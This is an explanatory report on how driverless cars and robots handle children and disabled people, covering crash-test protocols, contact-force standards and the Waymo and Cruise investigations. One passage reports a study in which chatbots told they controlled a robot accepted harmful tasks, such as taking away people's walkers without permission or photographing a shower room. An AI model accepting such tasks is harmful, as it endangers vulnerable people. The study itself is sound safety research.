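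One system adjusts its caution to each pedestrian. A model describes the camera image in words, and a language model uses that description, the recorded movement and a few worked examples to infer the pedestrian's age group (child, adult or senior) and whether they will yield. The car then applies a braking margin for that age group. In 200 cases in the Carla driving simulator, conflicts fell from 124 to 33, and the average time to get through the intersection fell from 13.5 to 11.8 seconds. Compared with one margin for everyone, the age-specific margins reduced conflicts by 60% for children and 54.5% for seniors.

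Those last two figures probably rest on few events, since only 33 conflicts remained across all ages and a fall from 11 to 5 would produce the 54.5%. Simulated children also move as their programmers decided. On real roads, the system correctly judged whether the pedestrian would yield in 21 of 24 crossings (87.5%). A wider margin reduces conflicts for any pedestrian, so the fairest comparison would be with a car that gives everyone the child's margin. That car would be somewhat slower, but it could not mistake a child for an adult and brake too late.

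### Robots that take instructions from a language model

In Pu and colleagues' car, the language model interprets the scene and a separate controller brakes. Other designs let a language model choose the robot's action. The model receives an instruction and a list of possible actions, and the robot takes the one the model gives the highest probability. Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, tested what happens when the instruction mentions a person's disability. They tested this only in text, without running a physical robot.

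One experiment completed sentences such as "I need help to cook dinner" with pairs of people and compared the probabilities that language models gave each version. GPT-3.5 favoured the nondisabled person by an average of 0.67 for cooking dinner, and by 0.98 for carrying a heavy box, whatever the disability. Mistral 7B, a small open model, favoured the disabled person by about a third on both tasks. When the text described a factory robot deciding how far to trust a co-worker, GPT-3.5 chose "low" for blind and paralysed people.

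It also predicted that an autistic person would want the robot to stand far away. Azeem and colleagues consider this harmful because keeping one's distance from disabled people is a common way of slighting them. Leaving extra room makes sense when a robot is driving past someone on crutches, so designers need to distinguish the clearance a robot keeps while moving from how close it comes to talk.

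In the other experiment, in December 2023, the team told four chatbots that they controlled a robot with arms and asked them to rate a list of tasks, 31 of them harmful, as acceptable or unacceptable. HuggingChat accepted ten of the harmful tasks, ChatGPT eight, Gemini three and Microsoft's Copilot one. The only harmful task all four accepted was moving people's mobility aids into a corner, with no mention of permission.

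The chatbots rejected harmful acts more reliably when the task named the act than when it only described it. All four refused "sexual predation", but two accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes. Similarly, moving a walker into a corner sounds like tidying up unless the model takes into account that the owner can't walk over to get it. Azeem and colleagues say a robot should move a walker out of the way only with the owner's permission, even though care staff do so every day, because the owner may be stranded without it.

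The team ran each prompt only once under each condition, and chatbots can answer differently on a second try, so the counts are rough. They also describe models from 2023, which newer ones have surpassed. The results suggest a simple precaution, which is to ask the chatbot whether a task is acceptable as well as how difficult it is. When the team asked both questions instead of only the second, the share of tasks the chatbots handled wrongly fell from about a fifth to about an eighth. For mobility aids, a developer can avoid relying on the model's judgement by programming the robot to ask the owner before touching one.

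## Physical tests, crash dummies and contact limits

A physical test runs perception, prediction and planning together in a real car, and measures whether the car hits a dummy and how fast. Most official tests examine *automatic emergency braking* (AEB), which brakes an ordinary car when a collision is imminent and the driver has not reacted.

### A child behind a parked car

Euro NCAP, the European New Car Assessment Programme, runs a voluntary safety rating (ETSC, *Euro NCAP*, 2026). Its most demanding child test is in its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026). Two dark cars parked at the roadside hide a child dummy. A moving platform carries the dummy into the road at 5 km/h, timed so that the approaching car will hit it unless something intervenes. The test covers car speeds from 10 to 60 km/h, in steps of 10. The dummy's speed may vary by only 0.2 km/h, and the car must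 stay within 5 centimetres of its planned line. The run ends when the car stops, when it touches the dummy, or when one has left the other's path.

The parked cars limit how soon any sensor can detect the child. Suppose the test car is 1.8 metres wide and passes them with a metre to spare. A camera in the middle of the windscreen first sees the child when she is about 2 metres from the camera's path. At 5 km/h she covers that distance in 1.4 seconds. The results below use the half-second reaction and the braking of 6 metres per second squared from earlier examples.

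| Car's speed | Child's speed | Distance when she appears | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 5 km/h | 12 m | 10 m | stops in time |
| 50 km/h | 5 km/h | 20 m | 23 m | hits her at 22 km/h |
| 30 km/h | 11 km/h | 6 m | 10 m | hits her at 26 km/h |
| 50 km/h | 11 km/h | 9 m | 23 m | hits her at 46 km/h |

Harder braking would save the child in the second row. The car would need to brake at 7.4 metres per second squared, which good tyres can deliver on dry asphalt. From 60 km/h, it would need to brake at about 8.9 metres per second squared, which is close to the limit on a surface that only just meets Euro NCAP's minimum for grip.

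In the last two rows, no brakes could stop the car before it hit the child. Even at 30 km/h, the car would have to slow at 25 metres per second squared, nearly three times what its tyres can manage. Euro NCAP describes the child in its test as "running", but the child moves at 5 km/h, which is a brisk adult walk. A child running at 3 metres per second is moving at 11 km/h, and to avoid hitting her the car has to be going slowly before she appears.

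### Which bodies the tests contain

The child dummy follows the international standard ISO 19206-2. It is about 1.15 metres tall, the height of a six- or seven-year-old, and has legs that swing as it moves. The adult dummy in the same standard is 1.8 metres tall.

The equivalent US test is part of Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, a legal requirement for new cars and light trucks. Its text is in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR) as *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, runs a similar test for its ratings. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Low Speed Collisions Protocol* (2026) adds three tests that resemble accidents in driveways and car parks.

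| Test | What the child dummy does | Car's speed | Light | What earns credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euro NCAP, hidden child | steps out at 5 km/h | 10–60 km/h | day and night | no contact, or a slower impact |
| Euro NCAP, reversing | crosses behind the car at 5 or 8 km/h | pulling away | day | no contact |
| Euro NCAP, reversing | stands behind the car | 4 or 8 km/h | day | no contact |
| Euro NCAP, wrong pedal | stands 1.5 to 2 m in front | creeping | day | cutting the power |
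| FMVSS 127, hidden child | steps out at 5 km/h | 10–50 km/h | day | no contact |
| IIHS, hidden child | steps out from behind parked cars | 20 and 40 km/h | day | a large enough cut in speed |

In the wrong-pedal test, a robot or driver stamps on the accelerator with a child dummy just ahead of the car. The car earns its points if it does not respond to the pedal, even if it then rolls into the dummy.

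All the other pedestrian tests in these programmes use the adult dummy, including every test in the dark under FMVSS 127. A car can therefore meet the American standard without anyone having tested whether it brakes for a child at night.

UN Regulation 152, which applies in Europe, Japan and many other countries, has an easier pedestrian test, in which the pedestrian crosses at right angles at 5 km/h with nothing blocking the view. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists stricter pedestrian requirements phased in from May 2024. In September 2025 Germany suggested further work on braking for pedestrians at night, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for improvements to the AEBS Regulations*.

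None of these four programmes requires a test with a wheelchair user, a person with a walking frame, a toddler or a person on the ground. The closest thing to a toddler in American rules is a cylinder about 81 centimetres tall, which a different standard, FMVSS 111, requires to be visible in a car's reversing camera. That standard covers what the driver can see and doesn't require the car to brake. Companies can run more tests voluntarily, as the driverless-taxi firm Cruise did with a toddler-sized dummy.

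The lack of a toddler dummy matters most in the reversing tests. A two-year-old is roughly 30 centimetres shorter than the dummy used and may be sitting down, so a sensor that detects the dummy's chest could miss a toddler whose head is below its field of view.

### How much a child is worth in the rating

Frontal collisions account for 60 of the 100 points in Euro NCAP's Crash Avoidance category, according to *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme*. The hidden-child test is worth 2.5 of those 60 points, counting day, night and all variations, and the low-speed child tests are worth another 5. A car that failed every child-dummy test would therefore lose 7.5 of the 100 points.

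Euro NCAP also gives part marks to cars that hit the dummy at low speed. In a test at 60 km/h, a car that hits it at up to 10 km/h earns three-quarters of the marks for that run, and one that hits it at between 10 and 20 km/h earns half. This rewards a car for making an unavoidable impact less severe, but it means a good score doesn't guarantee that the car missed the child dummy. FMVSS 127 allows no contact, but its range of test speeds ends at 50 km/h.

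Euro NCAP's tests could include wheelchair users through *robustness layers*, which are variations on the standard tests. One layer varies the "type" of road user, and another varies appearance, such as colour, shape or accessories. The protocol's examples of type include vans and standing scooters but no pedestrians, so a carmaker may choose which types of pedestrian to present.

Euro NCAP's *Field Data Template* (2026) requires a carmaker to supply at least three video clips, each 3 to 5 seconds long, in which its system classifies the road user correctly. Three such clips don't show how often the system misses road users. The template has spaces for a detection rate and a false alarm rate, but it sets no threshold for either, and carmakers may leave out figures they consider commercially sensitive.

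The reward is slight too. Euro NCAP divides the robustness points for each scenario equally among its layers. Adding up the shares for pedestrian type gives

0.25/7 + 0.25/9 + 0.5/10 ≈ 0.11

of the 100 points. A carmaker gains almost nothing in the rating by showing that its cars recognise a wheelchair user.

### The American deadline

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued FMVSS 127 in May 2024 and estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). Those figures cover collisions between vehicles as well as collisions with pedestrians. In November 2024, NHTSA corrected an error in the hidden-child scenario and rejected most of the changes carmakers had asked for. The carmakers' trade group challenged the standard in court in January 2025. The case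 has been on hold since February 2025 while the government reviews the rule.

Most manufacturers had until 1 September 2029 to comply. In late November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to 1 September 2031 (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). Small manufacturers get an extra year under either date. NHTSA administrator Jonathan Morrison said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary, and found it odd that the same department was speeding up approval of automated vehicles, which also depend on automatic braking.

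NHTSA also runs a five-star rating for car buyers. It delayed adding pedestrian braking to that rating by a year, to the 2027 model year (Insurance Journal, 2025). Carmakers had complained that some test procedures were missing.

### How cars have done against the child dummy

In 2019 the American Automobile Association (AAA) tested four new saloons at 20 mph (32 km/h). The cars hit a child dummy that came out from between two parked cars in 89% of runs, and an adult dummy crossing in the open in 60%. If the parked cars were positioned as in Euro NCAP's test, a car at that speed would have had about 13 metres to stop and needed 11, so the failures probably came from late detection or late decisions rather than the brakes.

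Cars have improved since, but it is less clear how much they have improved for children. According to Streetsblog NYC's *Four Things to Know About the Historic Automatic Emergency Braking Rule* (2024), only 11% of the pedestrian braking systems in an IIHS test of 2023 models avoided the dummy in every condition. That figure combines adult and child tests, and a system that failed once counts the same as one that failed every time.

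The best-known child-dummy runs of 2025 were public demonstrations. In March, the engineer and video-maker Mark Rober drove a Tesla on Autopilot at a child dummy. The car stopped when the dummy was in plain view but hit it in thick fog and in heavy spray, while a car with lidar stopped in both. In June, the Dawn Project, a campaign group, reported that a Tesla using Full Self-Driving (Supervised) had passed a stopped school bus and hit a child-sized dummy in eight runs. The group's founder heads a company that sells software to carmakers. Both demonstrations show that such failures can happen, but not how often, because the organisers chose the conditions.

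Rober's fog and spray tests do show a gap in the official tests. FMVSS 127 excludes testing in rain, in fog or towards a low sun. Euro NCAP assesses performance in bad weather only through evidence supplied by the carmaker.

### What a pass leaves open

A pass is good evidence that a car can detect this dummy, on this kind of track, and brake in time. It is weaker evidence that the car will do so every time. For the hidden child in daylight, Euro NCAP's laboratory picks three runs at random from the standard conditions, and the carmaker can pay to repeat a failed run twice, in which case both repeats must succeed. Suppose a car avoids the dummy in 80% of runs. Its chance of passing each test is

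0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8² ≈ 0.93

and its chance of passing all three is about 0.93³, or 80%. A car that hits the child one time in five would usually get full marks.

A pass also doesn't show that the car is cautious enough to slow down beside a row of parked cars, because both protocols hold it at a constant speed until it warns the driver or brakes. They test detection and last-second braking but barely test prediction, since the dummy walks in a straight line at a steady speed and never hesitates or turns back.

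Engineers may tune a system to the dummy, since they know its height, its gait and the distance to the parked cars, and a good score helps to sell cars. Euro NCAP chooses test runs at random, which makes it harder to tune a car to a few speeds. Under Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026), the laboratory may also start the child dummy a metre closer, swap the two parked cars, or have the dummy walk out between them, but it uses the same child dummy each time.

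Small changes to a dummy can greatly affect test results. In January 2025 IIHS reported night-time tests on three cars with an adult dummy in different clothes. When the dummy wore reflective strips like those that make road workers easier for drivers to see, two of the cars did not slow down at all. IIHS did not show that anyone had tuned those cars to the standard dummy, and glare from the strips may have interfered with the cameras.

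A wheelchair user differs from the dummy much more than that, and doesn't have its swinging legs. A car might still brake for a wheelchair, because the metal frame should reflect radar well, but without a test nobody outside the company knows whether it would.

Standard-setters have good reasons for keeping their tests few and exact. American law requires a safety standard to be practicable and stated in objective terms, so that a manufacturer can tell in advance whether its car complies. Two laboratories also have to get the same result from the same car. Euro NCAP allows a tolerance of 2 km/h in impact speed because results vary between laboratories. It also relies on carmakers' own data for some high-speed tests with vehicle targets, because running these tests could damage equipment or injure staff.

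These reasons explain why there is no wheelchair test yet, but they are weaker grounds for never having one. Laboratories would first have to agree on a standard wheelchair dummy that looks right to cameras, radar and lidar, survives being hit, and moves like a wheelchair in use. Designing it and reaching that agreement would take years. Once the dummy existed, the tests would be cheap to run. Euro NCAP tests the hidden-child scenario with five runs by day and five by night, and a wheelchair test could use the same number.

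### Force limits for robots that touch people

A car must not touch anyone, but many robots work so close to people that some contact is likely. Standards therefore limit how hard these robots may press against or strike a person. The best-known limits come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, now includes them.

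The specification divides the body into regions and sets two limits for each, one for when the robot traps someone against a surface and one for when it bumps someone who is free to move away. Ten newtons (N) is roughly the weight of a one-kilogram bag of sugar.

| Body region | Limit when trapped | Limit for a brief bump |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | no contact allowed |
| Skull and forehead | 130 N | no contact allowed |
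| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N |
| Hand and fingers | 140 N | 280 N |
| Thigh and knee | 220 N | 440 N |

Pressure has separate limits because the same force hurts more through a sharp edge. A push of 140 N on the breastbone through one square centimetre exceeds the limit there of 120 N per square centimetre. Spreading the same push over four square centimetres reduces the pressure to 35 N per square centimetre. Testers check a robot by having it strike or squeeze a sensor mounted on a spring and a soft pad, chosen to match the stiffness of the body region.

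The pressure limits rest on a study at the University of Mainz, in which researchers pressed a probe against 100 healthy adults until each reported pain. The limit for each spot on the body is the 75th percentile of those readings, so about three-quarters of the volunteers felt pain at or below it. The limits are meant to prevent injury, so contact within them can still hurt. The study included no children, frail older people or people with brittle bones.

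Children differ from those volunteers in height as well as in tolerance. A robot arm that swings across a workbench a metre above the floor would hit a standing adult in the abdomen, where the specification allows a bump of 220 N. It would hit a six-year-old in the face, where the specification allows no bump. The same robot can therefore comply with the specification around adults but violate it when a child approaches.

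The specification also gives a formula for the speed at which a robot may bump someone:

v = F / √(μk), where μ = 1 / (1/m₁ + 1/m₂)

Here *F* is the force limit, *k* the stiffness of the body region, *m₁* the mass of the part of the body that moves, and *m₂* the moving mass of the robot. For an adult's chest, the specification uses an *m₁* of 40 kilograms and a *k* of 25,000 newtons per metre. A robot with a moving mass of 20 kilograms may then travel at up to 0.49 metres per second.

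Entering a child's chest mass as 10 kilograms, with nothing else changed, raises the permitted speed to 0.69 metres per second, because a lighter body is easier to push aside. If the child could tolerate only half the force, the permitted speed would fall to 0.34 metres per second. The correct speed depends on a pain or injury threshold for children, which researchers can't ethically measure by pressing on children until it hurts.

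This is a serious defect when a company puts an arm designed to these limits in a café, a school or a home, but not in a factory, where the employer can train the workers and keep children out.

### Service robots and humanoids

The 2014 edition of ISO 13482, the standard for robots used outside factories, covers three types of personal care robot: mobile servants, devices that assist a person's movements, and robots that carry people. It relies mainly on risk assessment. The manufacturer works out who could come into contact with the robot and how they could be hurt, then reduces each risk and tests the result. A competent assessment of a robot for family homes would include the risk to a crawling baby.

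The standard doesn't specify how much force a baby can take. According to its introduction, future editions are expected to include fuller data for groups such as children, older people and pregnant women. Without such data, manufacturers must choose their own limits, so two could choose very different ones and both claim to comply. A revision broadens the standard from personal care robots to service robots in general.

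Humanoids raise a problem that the older standards could mostly ignore. An industrial arm is bolted down, so cutting its power usually makes it safer. A two-legged robot stays upright only by constantly adjusting its balance, and if an emergency stop cuts its power, it falls. When a 60-kilogram robot topples and its centre of mass drops by 0.7 metres, it releases

60 × 9.8 × 0.7 ≈ 410 joules

A bump at the contact limit for an adult's chest transfers about 1.6 joules. If the robot fell on someone, only part of the fall's energy would go into their body, but even 1% would be more than twice that amount. A toddler at the robot's feet, or someone in a wheelchair with the brakes on, probably couldn't move out of the way in time.

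An ISO working group is drafting ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively. As with ISO/TS 15066, the first rules are for workplaces. A humanoid sold for the home would still need a safe response to a child grabbing its leg. Stopping suddenly could make it fall on the child, and stepping away could knock the child over.

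## Driverless cars and children: what investigations found

After an incident on a public road, investigators have to work out from video and the vehicle's logs how fast a child was moving and when the child came into view, whereas engineers on a test track already know this about the dummy. In the United States, two federal agencies do most of this work. The NTSB looks for the probable cause of a crash and recommends changes, while NHTSA regulates vehicle safety and can order recalls.

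NHTSA has asked companies for data that would distinguish between the three failures. In *Information Request ID PE23018-02* (2023), it asked Cruise whether the software had correctly detected and classified everyone involved throughout each conflict with a pedestrian. It also asked for video synchronized with the paths the software had predicted for others and planned for its own car. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), it put similar questions to Waymo about school buses. Full public answers would settle several of the disputes below.

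### The Santa Monica collision

On Friday 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., an empty Waymo taxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The most detailed official account is the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report that draws on video from a school security camera and from the car.

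The Waymo had dropped off a passenger in front of the school, turned left into 24th Street and headed north at 17 mph (27 km/h). In the opposite lane, five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign. The girl got out of the last one through its right rear door, on the side away from the Waymo. She moved towards the front of the vehicle and crossed quickly through the gap between it and the next one, a Chevrolet Suburban, a large SUV that stood between her and the approaching Waymo. The Waymo braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

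Other accounts describe the stationary vehicles differently. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, with several other double-parked vehicles, a crossing guard and other children nearby. NHTSA wrote this five days after the crash, on the day Waymo filed its required report. The NTSB's version is probably more accurate about the queue, because it is later and based on video. The difference hardly matters for judging the car's caution, because in both versions the Waymo was driving past a line of stationary vehicles near a school at drop-off time, when children are likely to be getting out.

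### Was the car speeding?

College Towns' *Waymo Hits a Kid Walking to School*, written after a visit to the site but before the exact location of the crash was public, says that the car was speeding because the limit outside the school is 15 mph when children are present. The NTSB has since placed the crash in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of the 15 mph zone. The car was therefore under the limit when it began to brake, unless it began more than 40 feet before the impact, while still in the 15 mph zone.

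It might still have broken the lower limit a moment earlier. Newton, in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, thinks this likely, but the figures don't require it. Suppose the car left the 15 mph zone at exactly 15 mph (6.7 metres per second), accelerated to 17 mph (7.6 metres per second) over the next 7 metres, and braked over the remaining 5. The acceleration it needed is

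(7.6² − 6.7²) / (2 × 7) ≈ 0.9 metres per second squared

which is gentle for a car pulling away from a junction. The vehicle's speed log would settle the question, and NHTSA says it will examine whether the car kept to posted limits. Newton also credits the NTSB with finding that the car did not behave recklessly and that there was no evidence of speeding. The NTSB's preliminary report contains neither finding.

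### Waymo's comparison with an attentive driver

The figures for the impact itself come from the company. In Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), it says that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before touching her. Waymo's model of a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The energy of an impact rises with the square of the speed, so the modelled driver would have hit her with at least

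(14 / 6)² ≈ 5.4

times as much energy. If the model is right, the car's fast reaction may have spared her a serious injury.

The comparison gives both drivers the same starting speed. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on automated vehicle safety, considers this its main flaw. He says in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that Waymo's argument follows its NIEON model, which represents an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the conflict. Such a model tests how well a driver responds once a child is visible, but not whether the driver should already have slowed down.

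Waymo's own numbers show how much the starting speed matters. Over a given distance, steady braking removes the same amount from the square of the speed, however fast the car was going. The Waymo's braking took it from 17 mph to 6 mph, so over the same distance it would have brought a car to a complete stop from

√(17² − 6²) ≈ 16 mph

The car could have stopped just short of the girl if it had been going one mile per hour slower. This estimate relies on Waymo's rounded figures, but it holds regardless of how hard the car braked.

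Assuming braking of 6 metres per second squared, as in earlier examples, Waymo's figures imply that the modelled human driver starts to brake about 0.35 seconds later than the car did. The table assumes that the car reacts in 0.45 seconds and the driver in 0.8 seconds, and that the girl comes into view at the same distance each time.

| Speed before braking | Impact speed, Waymo's reaction | Impact speed, attentive driver's reaction |
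|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | stops in time | 9 mph |
| 14 mph | stops in time | 6 mph |
| 13 mph | stops in time | stops in time |

An attentive driver going 3 mph slower would thus have done as well as the Waymo, and one going 4 mph slower would have missed the girl. She had also nearly crossed the car's path, since she came from its left and it hit her near its right headlight. A car that arrived a fraction of a second later might have passed behind her without having to stop.

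Koopman told Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that a careful, competent driver would have adjusted to the confusion of school drop-off or taken another route, avoiding the need for an emergency stop. The College Towns writer, who generally favours automated vehicles, found stop signs about 50 yards apart around the school and thought cars should pass very slowly at drop-off. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, however, Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco argues that Waymos keep to the speed limit, unlike many human drivers in school zones, and that a faster car would have hurt the girl more.

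These views are compatible, because a typical driver might have been going faster than the Waymo and a careful one slower. It seems reasonable to expect 13 mph or less beside a queue of parents' cars outside a school, particularly from a car with no passenger in a hurry. What the car could detect before the girl emerged also matters. If its sensors had picked her up getting out of the vehicle, for instance, the case for slowing down would be much stronger. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA safety adviser, has asked Waymo to release the video so that others can see what the girl was doing beforehand.

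NHTSA opened its investigation on 28 January to decide whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near the school. The investigation is apparently unfinished. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report from November, mentions it but gives no outcome. When the NTSB released its preliminary report on 3 March 2026, it was still investigating every aspect of the crash and had not named a probable cause.

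So far there is no public evidence that the car failed to detect the girl or misjudged her path once she was in view. If it failed, it was by driving with too little caution before she appeared, and neither agency has decided whether it did. The crash also provides little evidence about training data, because the Suburban would have hidden an adult too, and the car would probably have hit one who ran through the same gap.

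KQED adds that, according to federal records, this was the second time a Waymo had made contact with a child. It also reports that in Scottsdale, Arizona, in November 2025, a Waymo stopped on the foot of a teenage passenger who was getting out and stayed there until emergency crews lifted it. He went to hospital with moderate injuries. According to the police report, he said the car had told him to get out in the middle of the street. Waymo said he had opened the door while the car was travelling at 35 mph and tried to leave before it stopped. In either case, a car has to recognise what it has touched, then move off safely or get help quickly. NHTSA is also examining what the Waymo in Santa Monica did after the impact.

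### Passing stopped school buses

American states require drivers to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and extending its stop arm, a hinged sign on its left side. Children may be crossing in front of the bus, which hides them from traffic. A driver who stops protects them without having to see them. The rule can therefore protect children even from a driverless car that is poor at detecting them, provided the car recognises the bus and its signals.

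On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street on the right of a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first, then steered around the front of the bus and drove away along its left side. It passed close to the extended stop arm, the arm that keeps children from walking too near the front of the bus, and students who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and the agency thought other such incidents had very likely occurred.

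In a letter quoted by NPR (2025), the school district in Austin, Texas, listed 19 cases of Waymos illegally passing its school buses. In one, the car went past moments after a student had crossed in front of it, "while the student was still in the road". The count began at the start of the 2025–26 school year, according to KQED. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, according to Education Week (2026).

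Waymo finished updating its software on 17 November. On 5 December it announced a recall, which for a driverless fleet means a formal notice to the regulator and a software update. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its recent changes were enough and refused a request from Texas to suspend service in school districts. The recall, filed on 10 December, covered 3,067 vehicles. According to Reuters, the defect could make a car pass a school bus after initially slowing or stopping for it.

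The violations continued after the company tested its cars with Austin's school buses in December. By 20 January the district had counted 24, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026), though Education Week gives 23. One, on 14 January, involved a bus on a special-needs route. The NTSB opened its own investigation on 23 January, the day of the Santa Monica collision.

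### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026) describes one of the Austin incidents in detail. On the morning of 12 January, a bus was picking up students on a road with two lanes in each direction and a turning lane, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

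The car then sent a question to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus during the same stop, four before the Waymo and one after. Nobody was hurt.

The Waymo had detected the bus, since it reacted to it. Its question to the assistant suggests that its software could not tell whether the signals were on, which would be a problem with perceiving a vehicle's lights rather than a child. The assistant's answer was clearly wrong, and the software acted on it although the stop arms were still extended. A more cautious design would keep the car still until its own sensors also indicated that the signals were off, though the car would sometimes wait needlessly behind buses with faulty lights.

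The incident also suggests that more training data might not be enough to solve the problem. With better examples of school buses, the car might not have needed to consult a remote assistant. Once it did, the outcome depended on the assistant's answer and how much weight the software gave it. In its December 2025 letter, NHTSA had already asked Waymo to explain the role of remote assistants and the criteria that a car or an assistant uses to decide whether the car may pass a stopped bus.

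### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query* on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether an earlier recall had fixed the defect. NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo reported that every affected vehicle had the new software. The query was still open at the start of December 2026.

Most of the incidents came after the fix, so it did not end the violations. This does not mean that the fix made the cars worse, because almost a year passed between the update and the query, and by then school districts knew to look for Waymos on their bus cameras. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) on Bot Mutiny, a website that tracks incidents involving robots. If so, a later change may have worked, but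 citations miss any illegal pass that nobody records or that the police do not act on.

NHTSA has not released the total, which probably exceeds the districts' published counts. Austin had documented 19 of its 24 violations by the end of November, so most of its reported violations happened before the fix or within two weeks after it. If most of the total came after the fix, NHTSA must know of many other violations, either later in Austin or in other cities.

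Waymo and Koopman also disagree about whether Waymos pass school buses more often than human drivers do. Waymo says its cars are safer than humans around school buses, while Koopman says the available data suggest they are perhaps ten times worse. A comparison requires knowing how many stopped buses the cars met as well as how many they passed. If the cars in Austin had met 10,000 stopped buses by mid-January, the district's count of 24 violations would mean one pass in about 400 encounters. With 1,000 encounters, it would mean one in about 40. NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of encounters in its letter. Even with that number, the comparison would be rough, because bus cameras film human violations too and not every district has cameras. Riggs also told KQED that the cases differ and that Waymo was not wholly to blame for all of them.

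In the publicly described cases, the cars broke a traffic rule and drove with too little caution, but none of the cases shows that a car failed to detect a child. Waymo has pointed out that there were no collisions. This is true of the Austin incidents, but it offers limited reassurance. It could mean that the cars can detect and avoid a child who steps out, but it could equally mean that no child stepped out at the wrong moment.

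### What Cruise wrote about children

The clearest evidence that a company itself linked scarce data to risk for children comes from internal safety documents at Cruise, then General Motors' driverless-taxi company. The news site The Intercept reported on the documents in November 2023. In one assessment, quoted in Gizmodo's *Cruise knew its robotaxis struggled to detect children* (2023), Cruise wrote that "Cruise AVs may not exercise additional care around children." The company wrote that it needed to tell children from adults so that its cars could be more careful around children. It was also concerned that it had too little data on how children behave.

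The documents described two tests. In a simulation, Cruise could not rule out that a fully driverless car would have hit a child, according to TheStreet's *General Motors’ Cruise defends itself from recent allegations*. In a physical test, a car detected a toddler-sized dummy but still hit it with a mirror at 28 mph (45 km/h), according to The Daily Beast's *Cruise Kept Driverless Cars on the Road Despite Issues Detecting Children*. The Intercept also reported that Cruise ran fewer cars in the daytime, which would reduce how many children its cars encountered but not the chance of hitting a child during each encounter.

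Cruise spokesperson Erik Moser told TheStreet that the article was "misrepresenting" the company's practices. Cruise acknowledged that its software had struggled to track children at the roadside in simulations, but said it had solved this during testing, without explaining how. The company also said that its cars had never hit a child on the road, and that it had estimated the risk at one collision with a child per 300 million miles and had since reduced it.

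That estimate averages over every mile the fleet drives, including miles at night and on roads with no children nearby, so it understates the risk when a child is near. If a child were close to the car's path in one mile out of 1,000, the same estimate would mean one collision for every 300,000 of those miles. The figure must also have come largely from simulations and assumptions, because no company could have observed enough collisions with children to measure such a rate. Simulations need realistic child behaviour, and Cruise had written that it lacked data on this.

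The documents are relevant to all three failures. Difficulty tracking children at the roadside is a perception problem. Too little data on how children behave makes it harder to predict where they will go. The statement about additional care is the closest to an admission of too little caution in any of these cases, although a car that was careful enough around everyone would not need to treat children differently.

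The dummy test is harder to classify. The car's mirror struck the dummy, so the dummy was probably at the edge of the car's path, and the car passed too close. If the car detected the dummy early enough to slow down or move over, the fault lay in prediction or planning. If it detected the dummy only from a few metres away, too late to do either, the failure was late detection. The news reports above don't give the distance at first detection, which would settle this.

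NHTSA was already investigating Cruise when the article appeared. It had opened a case on 16 October 2023 after two crashes involving pedestrians and two public reports of Cruise cars pushing into crosswalks where people were walking. In one video in its file, described in 404 Media's *Feds have no idea how many times Cruise driverless cars hit pedestrians*, a car accelerates into a crosswalk while two women and two children are slowly crossing. The video shows that the car left them too little room, but because it was taken from outside, it can't show whether the car had detected them.

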